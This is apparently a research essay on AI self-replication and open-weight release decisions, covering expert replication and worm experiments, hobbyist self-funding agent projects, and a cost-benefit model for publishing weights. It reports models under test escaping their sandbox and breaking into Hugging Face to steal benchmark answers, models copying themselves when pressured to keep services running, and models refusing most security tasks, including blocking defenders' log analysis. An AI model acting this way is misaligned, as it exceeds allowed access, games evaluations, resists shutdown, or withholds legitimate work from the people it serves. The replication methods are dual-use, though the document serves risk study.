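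In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. Each machine needed one high-end chip, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent.

The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers had planted a single, simple weakness in each, and none had a web application firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored login details for the whole machine where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, which already had the expensive chips that a copy of the model needs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with such chips that are reachable over the internet and badly protected, but they didn't test this at scale.

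Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic. They worried less about an uncontrolled AI than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. Results from more realistic targets partly support their caution. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published a month later, the best system solved only 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications.

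Low success rates are not very comforting in themselves, because a copy can keep trying. If each copy attacks a machines before someone removes it, and each attack succeeds with chance s, it leaves behind an average of

a × s

new copies. The number of copies grows whenever this is more than one. At a success rate of 6%, 17 targets per copy would be enough, and at 33% it would take four. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy would therefore have plenty of time, and would be much more likely to run out of suitable targets.

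### A worm that runs on a single chip

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a mainly academic team from Toronto and Cambridge, tried a larger and more varied set of targets in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. These included servers, office computers and small connected devices, all with weaknesses common in company networks.

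On average, the worm broke into 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or 62% of the network. The paper says the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the number of break-ins divided by the number of weaknesses the worm identified. One run reached seven generations of copies. Many of the copies did not include the model, because on machines without a suitable chip, the worm installed only the rest of its software and sent its queries to an infected machine that could run the model.

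Earlier studies, including RepliBench, had dismissed models of this size as too weak for serious hacking or replication. Guan and colleagues argue that the models could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge, so they built a harness that supplied it as needed. The worm also used public security advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. A few specialists thus closed an elicitation gap without training a new model.

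The team informed the Canadian government before publishing, left the details of the harness out of the paper, and plans to give vetted researchers access. This is a good way to allow an early response without helping attackers, but for now most outsiders cannot check the result. The team has not named the model, which its website describes as one "that anyone can download off the internet", according to Scientific American.

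### Anthropic tests another developer's model

The most recent full experiment came from a leading laboratory and used a competitor's open weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examined whether models could spread across cheap household electronics. The main test used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

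GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters instead of a copy of itself, because the imitation devices were too small for GLM-5.2. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit on success in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. Kurtzer is right that no model copied itself in the strict sense and that there was little to hack. But the experiment is good evidence about models' ability to start a copy, the step where several of Palisade's models had failed.

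Small models were surprisingly good at that step. One with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Wallstreetcn also reports that when each generation passed its notes on fixing errors to the next, the success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Amateurs could also improve their results by sharing notes.

Zhou and Freeman also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the researchers expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

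Other tests published that autumn covered the steps that Anthropic had made easy or left out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, which makes gaining access to machines less of an obstacle. Keeping that access is still difficult. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 succeeded at 64 of 203 such tasks, even with three attempts at each. None of these experiments tested whether a model could earn the money to rent its own machines and then complete the remaining steps.

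### Would a model do it unasked?

Palisade's agents copied models because they were told to, so the results are evidence of capability but give little evidence of whether the agents would replicate without instructions. Some other experiments pressured models without telling them to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when given access to a group of machines and pressured to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process kept shutting down the services that agents had deployed. Engineers routinely copy programs to keep services available, so a model's attempt to do the same is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

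AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own evaluations by the end of 2025, although its measure of the ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ability and propensity in one score by multiplying measures of a model's misaligned motives, its harmful capabilities (including some parts of replication) and its skill at evading monitoring. Across 13 models, ten of them open-weight, the score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models misbehaved undetected in simulations. By this reasoning, a model that can replicate but isn't inclined to is fairly safe on its own. Its lack of inclination offers little protection if its weights are open, because a user can give the model a motive in a prompt.

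### How long the models had been public

The table compares each open-weight model's release with the first published expert result on its ability to replicate.

| Model | Release | First result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | Fudan, March 2025 | About 9 months |
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | Fudan, December 2024 | Under 5 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Fudan, December 2024 | Under 3 months |
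| Qwen3.5-122B | February 2026 | Palisade, May 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | Palisade, May 2026 | A few weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 | 4 months |

The date used for GLM-5.2 is 13 June, when Z.ai first gave it to subscribers, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026). The Toronto team's delay can't be calculated because its model is unknown. These figures measure the time to publication, so the researchers probably had their results somewhat earlier. The tests also differ greatly in difficulty, and Qwen2-72B had to pass only the easy Fudan one. Even so, people could download a model with that basic copying ability about six months before anyone published a demonstration of it with any model.

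None of the developers in the table appears to have published a replication test before release. OpenAI also left replication out of its worst-case training of gpt-oss. Developers of closed models have tested for replication, but it now matters less in their decisions. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety policy no longer makes releases depend on it, and that in 2026 Anthropic removed replication from the capabilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards.

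On the public record, outsiders established before the developers did that these open-weight models could replicate. This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders finding a dangerous capability first, but the outsiders were a small number of experts. Two of the four teams that worked with open weights were mainly academic, one was a small non-profit and one belonged to a rival laboratory. Fudan's follow-up and the papers from Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic have 20 authors in total. In the search formula, n was very small and p was high. The developers could have hired people with the same skills and run similar tests before release.

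The delay may also shrink as tests become reusable. Palisade tested Qwen3.6-27B within weeks, probably because it had already built the experiment for older models. It has since published the test environment, so anyone with suitable hardware can test a new model on the day its weights appear.

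## Autonomous replication among hobbyists

Since late 2024, people outside the laboratories and research groups have also built agents that supposedly copy themselves or pay their own expenses, and have run them on the open internet with real money. These projects attracted far more people than the expert tests did, but the agents mostly copied something much smaller than a model.

An agent of this kind consists of a model, a harness and a few text files that hold its prompt, instructions and memories. The model usually runs on a company's servers, and anyone can download the harness. Copying the agent therefore means moving the text files to another machine, installing the harness there and connecting it to a hosted model. The files for an agent in OpenClaw, the most popular of these projects, take up about 50 kilobytes, while one of the models in the expert tests takes up 119 gigabytes,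 over two million times as much. The new machine also doesn't need a special chip. But the copy works only as long as somebody pays for the model and the hosting company doesn't cut off access.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing for cryptocurrency, launched Spore.fun, a system in which AI agents could reproduce, on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong studied it in *Spore in the Wild* (2025), using the original agent's posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers. Each agent issued a meme coin (a cryptocurrency bought mainly for speculation), promoted it on X, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the software created offspring by copying the parent's settings with small random changes and giving each copy its own wallet and coin. An agent that missed the target within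 a set time, such as 14 days, had to shut down. All the agents used the same language model, and a parent passed on only its settings.

The copying worked, but the population didn't last. The original agent had two offspring, and the next three generations had six, four and one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to two-thirds and a quarter, too few to keep the population going. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running. It had about $114,000 in its wallet, but its income depended on people speculating on its coin.

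Spore.fun's official rule was that only AI could create AI, but its developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect later generations from automated traders, which bought up new coins the moment they appeared. The developers also kept a kill switch. One team ran the whole experiment, while everyone else took part by trading coins or talking to the agents on X.

Hu and Rong's blockchain records are good evidence that the copies existed but weak evidence that the language model could replicate, because the developers had written the copying procedure in advance and it ran automatically when the coin reached its target. A much weaker model would have been copied in the same way if its coin had been as popular.

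### The automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen's Conway Research published the code for an agent it calls an automaton. The project's description, *Automaton*, presents it as "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve", although Spore.fun had made much the same promise over a year earlier. To replicate, an automaton rents a new virtual machine, puts money in a new wallet and writes a starting prompt for the copy, so the model has more to do than in Spore.fun. Automatons run on Conway's own cloud service, which offers one open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, alongside Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

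Wen said in an interview on 19 February that thousands of automatons were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen's evidence was that they kept checking GitHub for new versions of the software. This suggests that many copies were switched on, but not that they were supporting themselves. In the same interview, Wen described loading server credits $1,000 at a time, seeing the agents use them up within minutes, and maxing out personal credit cards to keep up, which suggests that the agents were not self-sustaining. Wen was vague about which ways of earning money worked.

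The number of people who ran automatons is unknown. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* shows that 4,524 people had starred the project on GitHub about three months after it began, but people can star a project without running it.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, claims to be written by an automaton that had run for over 230 hours. It reports that the agent started 371 copies, all of which had stopped, and had about $7.61 in credits left. The post recommends several ways to earn money but gives no income figures for any of them. Nobody seems to have verified the account. Even if it is accurate, the copies were temporary workers with tasks of up to four hours, so this was closer to a program splitting up a job than to an agent spreading.

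A similar project, Build or Die, publishes *The Graveyard*, a list of agents that have stopped. It had 66 entries, including agents that ran out of money and others that their users switched off. A list of failures can't show how many agents succeeded, but it is more candid than most builders' announcements.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a clear test for claims of this kind. An agent supports itself if

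E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is everything it spends in that period on the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They found little evidence that agents could meet this condition for long. In one test, leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

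Qu and colleagues also cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They mention a dollar an hour as a very low cost for running an agent. At that rate, the agent would spend $168 a week and have about $32 left for everything else, including copies of itself.

Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in the open, where others can watch them develop. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless shared Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's doubts about agents without meaningful human oversight, but also wanted more experiments like this in controlled settings. Wen's argument would be stronger if Conway Research published what its agents earned and who paid their bills. Without that information, outsiders can watch the code but can't tell whether the agents are any closer to independence.

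### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw had far more users and grew the fastest of the three projects. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it as a personal assistant that runs on its user's machine, connects to services such as email, and calls whichever model the user chooses. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of copies the security company could see on the public internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. Many more people probably ran it without exposing it to the internet.

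An OpenClaw agent with control of a computer could copy its files to another one, though OpenClaw isn't designed to replicate. There seems to be no verified case from early 2026 of an agent doing this on its own and then paying for the copy.

Much of the excitement was about Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January and officially allowed only AI agents to post. It claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents, and people could pose as agents to post.

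Most of what replicated on Moltbook was text, and the pattern looks more like spam than like agents reproducing. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues found one message for creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times across 136 agents, or about 18 times per agent. They also estimated that 13.7% of the 27,269 agents they studied belonged to groups that each had a single operator.

### Who was really posting?

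Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared their hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of agents' posts to investigate whether they had produced this content on their own.

OpenClaw agents checked Moltbook on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An owner who told an agent to post immediately would disrupt that rhythm. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation,

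CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average time between its posts and σ is the standard deviation of those times. An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours has a CoV of about 0.2. One with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Posts at completely random times would have a CoV of about 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified.

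Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as neither. Li then looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral topics. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the "neither" group, but such posts became seven times rarer after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Moltbook's instructions had suggested the fifth topic, agents talking about "my human", and the origin of the sixth, a supposed secret language, was unclear. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people drove most of the viral episodes.

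This conclusion is probably right, but timing is a rather poor guide to authorship. An owner can write a manifesto into an agent's instructions and let the agent post on schedule, and a simple script can post every four hours without any model. An agent can also post irregularly because its server keeps crashing. Li had no posts with known authors to check the method against, and 82% of agents had posted too rarely to classify.

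Li's main check used Moltbook's shutdown at the start of February. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but the paper's final overall figure is 54.8%, which makes the contrast considerably smaller. Li also says in one place that agents under human control came back first, and in another that agents on a schedule did. In a version dated five days earlier, Li had classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and found that their timing agreed with other signs of human involvement. With more data and a stricter method, the autonomous share fell and the agreement disappeared.

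Wiz found that people could easily post as agents, which supports Li's conclusion without relying on timing. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe Moltbook's religions as spontaneous. They counted almost 20,000 mentions of religion, but who first raised the subject can't be determined from that count.

The same uncertainty applies to any post in which an agent claims to have copied itself. curl's maintainers could test a doubtful bug report by running the code, but readers who see a screenshot of an agent's post have no code to run. A convincing claim would need records of the new machine, the payment for it and every instruction the owner gave the agent.

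### What the crowd did expose

The most solid discoveries from this period concerned poor security. Wiz's researchers found a key in Moltbook's web page within minutes that gave access to its whole database. The database contained 1.5 million access tokens, which an attacker could have used to take over any agent on the site. It also contained 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included passwords to other companies' services. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and he had fixed the last hole about three hours later.

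Agents also leaked information in public. Zhang and colleagues counted 25,376 possible leaks in posts and comments over nine days, including 572 strings that looked like access keys and 6,128 fragments of system prompts. One agent was responsible for 8,118 of the possible leaks, almost a third.

Meanwhile, many OpenClaw users had put their agents' control panels on the public internet. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, records that a security researcher found hundreds of these panels on 25 January and used some of them to obtain passwords for connected services and take full control of the agent's software environment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the firm SecurityScorecard had found exposed panels at 28,663 internet addresses and flagged 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote takeover. The firm's count of exposed instances later passed 40,000, according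 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys could still see 63,070 live instances on 31 March, even though exposure had fallen since February. The companies counted in different ways, so these figures don't form a single trend. Most of the exposed panels that Censys saw in January still required an access token, so an exposed panel isn't necessarily unprotected.

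These discoveries depended on both amateurs and professionals. Tens of thousands of users tried the software in ways that a small test team was unlikely to reproduce, and security specialists then worked out what had gone wrong, much as in the bug bounties.

These flaws could make replication easier, though none of them is a dangerous capability of a model. An exposed agent comes with a running machine, an installed harness and often a paid account with a model provider. If someone else's agent took it over, that agent would have almost everything it needs to run a copy of itself, without having to earn money.

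### Does copying the files matter more?

Some people who worry about AI risk use the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that copy their own files but not the model's weights. They argue that such agents could cause trouble well before models can reliably copy their own weights. An agent of this kind needs only a cheap server and access to a model, so it doesn't have to move a huge file or get a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, two steps at which models often failed in the expert tests.

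The next part of the argument is that agents would evolve. They can edit their own files, so copies would gradually come to differ. Any that were better at getting money or avoiding shutdown would leave more copies, which would inherit the useful changes. An agent could also deliberately improve its copies, which an ordinary computer virus can't do. Wen predicts something similar and welcomes it. Blockworks quotes Wen as saying, "The agents that find ways to earn will proliferate."

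People who make this argument mostly expect the kinds of harm computer viruses cause, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power. They consider a model that copies its own weights more dangerous, because no provider can switch it off. Replication that doesn't copy the weights matters more only in that it may come first and be much more common.

The most obvious defense is for model providers to block an agent's account. In early 2026 only a few companies offered models that could handle long tasks well, and any of them could have done this. But providers process so much text that an agent behaving like an ordinary customer may be hard to spot. The defense also weakens as open-weight models improve, since many companies can host the same model. By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks in June. Some sceptics had thought in early 2026 that open models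 would need six to nine months to match Opus 4.6.

Another reply is that some OpenClaw users found their agents quite passive and said they often asked permission before doing anything important. Websites also try to block automated sign-ups, and public blockchains make payments traceable. Better models and determined owners could probably overcome many of these obstacles.

Lack of money looks like the most serious obstacle. Agents that can't pay their bills shut down without anyone having to find them, as many in Build or Die did. Spore.fun's agents produced offspring for a while, but only during a boom in meme coins. Most of this evidence dates from early 2026 or before. An agent built on a current model might earn considerably more, so someone should repeat the experiment with proper financial accounts.

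### Who was first at what?

The public projects and the expert tests mostly attempted different things.

| Task | First known public project | First known expert demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model's weights and start the copy | No verified case | Fudan, December 2024 |
| Copy an agent's files and pay for the copy with real money | Spore.fun, between December 2024 and May 2025 | None among the main tests |
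| Break into another machine and install a model there | No verified case | Palisade, May 2026 |

Experts were clearly first at copying weights, but the public projects were first to run self-copying agents on live markets with real money, which the main expert tests had left out. However, AISI's RepliBench paper of April 2025 had already considered agents that copy themselves while calling a hosted model.

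Even the public's lead is qualified. Spore.fun's agents bought computing from Phala and automatons bought theirs from Conway, and in both cases the builder also controlled the supplier. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (September 2026) describes server software that buys hosting from an outside marketplace with Bitcoin and then copies itself there. The paper claims this is the first self-replicating system to get physical infrastructure through a commercial market. That may be true if suppliers controlled by the builder don't count, but the earlier projects had already done much of this.

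"Hobbyist" also describes the users of these projects better than their builders. Tong's team worked for a computing network, and Wen was building a cloud service. Their projects show that skilled developers can quickly get an experiment running in public, but not that many amateurs discovered replication before the experts did.

### Tinkering without the weights

Much of this activity used models that people reached through a hosted service, so it can't all be credited to open-weight models. An OpenClaw user can rewrite the prompt, change the agent's memories, add tools and connect it to other agents without downloading a model. The harness is open source whether or not the model's weights are public.

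Hosted models can still be open-weight, however. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* ranks the models that OpenClaw users reach through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. In a copy of the list from late 2026, *OpenClaw OpenRouter Usage*, StepFun's Step 5 Preview ranks first, followed by models from MiniMax and DeepSeek. All the companies in the top ten publish weights for at least some of their models. Across all of OpenRouter, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the text processed by models that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since people who want only Claude or ChatGPT can go straight to the developer.

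Someone who calls DeepSeek through OpenRouter has roughly the same freedom to experiment as someone who calls Claude, because neither can fine-tune the weights on their own machine or study the model's internal activity. Publishing the weights affects these users mainly by letting several companies host the model, which can lower the price and makes it harder for any one company to cut an agent off.

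To learn what open weights add, researchers would have to compare discoveries that required modifying a model with those anyone could have made through a hosted service. Spore.fun copied settings, the automaton copied prompts and wallets, and the leaks on Moltbook came from a badly configured database and careless posts. People could have made all of these discoveries with closed models.

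## What the evidence means for decisions to release weights

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o but could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, as Casper and colleagues point out. Copies also spread quickly. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, and by 2 September people had downloaded them 94,403 times and made several compressed versions that need less hardware, according to noze.

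A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, choose who gets access and withdraw it, as AISI explains. A developer that keeps the weights private can also repeat its tests as methods advance, as Redwood Research recommends, and act on the results. For example, if a new harness makes a year-old closed model good at replicating itself, the developer can restrict access the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can still run the test, but by then everyone else may have both the model and the harness.

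This control can be a disadvantage for users. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. Nobody can cut off people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, and AISI counts this reliability as a benefit of open weights.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, which is a good reason for caution. But whether to release a particular model also depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

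### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer already sells access to a new model and is deciding whether to publish its weights. The figures here are hypothetical, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

- B, the extra benefits of publishing the weights, is 100.
- q, the chance that the developer's tests missed a dangerous capability, is 5%.
- H, the harm that a missed capability would do before defences adapt, is 1,000.
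- s, the chance that the public would surface a missed capability, is 50%.
- W, the value of that warning in preparing for later and stronger models, is 300.

Compared with keeping the model closed, publishing is worth

B + q(sW − H),

which comes to 57.5, so the developer should publish. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Value of publishing |
|---|---|
| None | +57.5 |
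| The warning is worth 900 | +72.5 |
| The warning is worth nothing | +50 |
| The benefits are only 33 | −9.5 |
| The chance of a miss is 15% | −27.5 |
| The harm is 3,000 | −42.5 |

Tripling either the harm or the chance of a miss reverses the decision, as does cutting the benefits to a third. The value of the warning makes little difference because it counts only if the laboratory missed a dangerous capability and the public then found it, which happens 2.5% of the time.

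The size of the harm matters most because it has the widest range. If a missed capability could do $100 billion of damage, much less than a bad pandemic would cost, publishing the weights would be worthwhile only if the chance of a miss were below about 0.1%. No evaluation of an open-weight model comes close to showing that the chance is that low. If it were 5%, the warning would have to be worth $196 billion to justify publishing, almost twice the harm.

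H also depends on how long defences take to adapt. Suppose a hacking skill that evaluations missed does $100 million of harm a month for ten months. If closed models had the same skill six months earlier and defenders used that time well, only four months of harm remain and the value of publishing rises to 87.5. Defenders can't protect people from a new pathogen the way they patch software, so the same chance of a miss is much more worrying in biology.

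Amateurs' speed mainly affects s, one of the less important numbers. Faster amateurs may also increase H, since attackers can use what the amateurs publish. Evidence about q is more useful to a developer. OpenAI seems to have measured the hacking and biology skills of gpt-oss reasonably well before release. The developers of the open-weight models that later copied themselves in expert tests apparently hadn't tested for self-replication, so q was much higher for that capability.

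If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another does less harm (H), as developers often argue. But the benefits (B) and the value of the warning (W) are also smaller, because people could have used and tested the other model instead. If B, H and W all fall by 90%, publishing still stops being worthwhile when the chance of a miss reaches about 12%.

### What release gives evaluators and defenders

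The best argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can do things with them that no API allows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, lists several: checking a developer's claims against the model itself, studying its internal activity and attacking it with the same tools a real attacker would use. The replication experiments by Palisade and others depended on this access, and they gave the public a warning about stronger models that no developer of those weights had provided.

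Stronger closed models usually exist by the time an open-weight model comes out, so what amateurs find in it may come too late to warn the laboratories. Their findings are still useful to everyone else, who may learn little about what the laboratories discover in private.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial APIs. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have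 taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

OpenAI turned out to have caused the attack by accident, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that limited their internet access, used it to get past those limits, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers.

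Willison thinks the limits on hosted models may be making people less safe. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before they need it.

Other tests suggest that the problem is common. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for security work, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 90.6% of its attempts at a set of hacking puzzles, and Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts. These were offensive tasks, so the results don't show how often the models would refuse to analyse a log.

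Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This could have helped Hugging Face if it had registered in advance and the provider had allowed the analysis. Many smaller organisations won't think of registering until someone attacks them. Many of them lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2, so open weights might not help them much either.

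The incident also weakens the case for leaving the search for dangerous capabilities to laboratories. Repeated testing of a closed model is safe only if the model stays contained while its safeguards are off, and OpenAI's model did not stay contained. Hugging Face told the public about the attack five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source.

### GLM-5.2 and the case for restraint

The main independent evaluations of GLM-5.2 appeared too late to affect its release. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. AISI published its results later that month, and the non-profit SaferAI followed in August. CAISI needed only 22 days, so if Z.ai had given it the model three weeks earlier, the results would have arrived around the release date.

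SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

The capability result matters more than the absence of refusals that attracted attention, because people who have the weights can remove refusals anyway. Other tests qualify the capability result. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of leading closed models on short tasks. But it solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, on which three older closed models did better.

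Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open models by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about defences that a few large companies can install for everyone, such as browser updates. Papadatos's point is stronger for organisations that must update old equipment themselves.

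Closed models have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Both companies can fix these for all their users, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

Tse and colleagues argue that although few people have the expertise and computing power to modify the largest models, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. They therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. In the worked example, this means assuming a larger H for the same test score.

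### Getting many testers without full release

A developer can stage access to a model by letting a few outsiders use it before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to Z.ai's model card. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced a two-week delay while selected security partners tested the model, but published the weights after 11 days. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

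It is unclear whether the delay achieved anything. The model card gives many performance scores but no results from the partners' safety tests. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the weights themselves don't have to use those systems. Two months later, outside researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could turn recent Firefox fixes into working attacks.

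Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a better example of outsiders using such a gap. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI had intended to wait for the weights, but it and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before their release. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the program in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their overall estimate was less certain than usual.

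In the worked example, a short delay is easy to justify, but a long one is worthwhile only if the testers are good. Suppose the benefits of publishing arrive evenly over 20 months, after which newer models take over. A three-month delay then loses 15 of the 100 units of benefit. If testing during the delay catches half of the capabilities that the developer missed, and the developer responds by keeping the model closed and warning people, the plan is worth about 69, compared with 57.5 for publishing at once. If testing catches only a tenth of them, the plan is worth about 48, so publishing at once is better. A two-week delay loses only 2.5 units, so delaying is worth about 60 even if testing catches only a tenth.

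Developers can hold public contests before releasing a model. Gray Swan's 2025 contest included several unreleased models and attracted almost 2,000 people. OpenAI opened its gpt-oss contest on the day it released the weights, so no finding could have prevented the release. Contests have worked well for getting past refusals but have little record of finding new capabilities. None of the large ones seems to have offered prizes for beating the developer's own scores on dangerous tasks.

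A developer could also let outsiders fine-tune a model on its servers, while it keeps the weights and records each run. This would cover modifications that a website contest leaves out. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have already used commercial fine-tuning services to undo the safeguards of closed models, so useful tampering tests don't always require access to the weights. But METR found in its GPT-4 experiment that OpenAI's service allowed only one kind of training. Tse and colleagues say that a proper audit needs full access to the weights and the model's internal activity. A developer could give that access to a few trusted teams, though not to thousands of strangers. No study seems to have compared what people find under supervision with what they find on their own.

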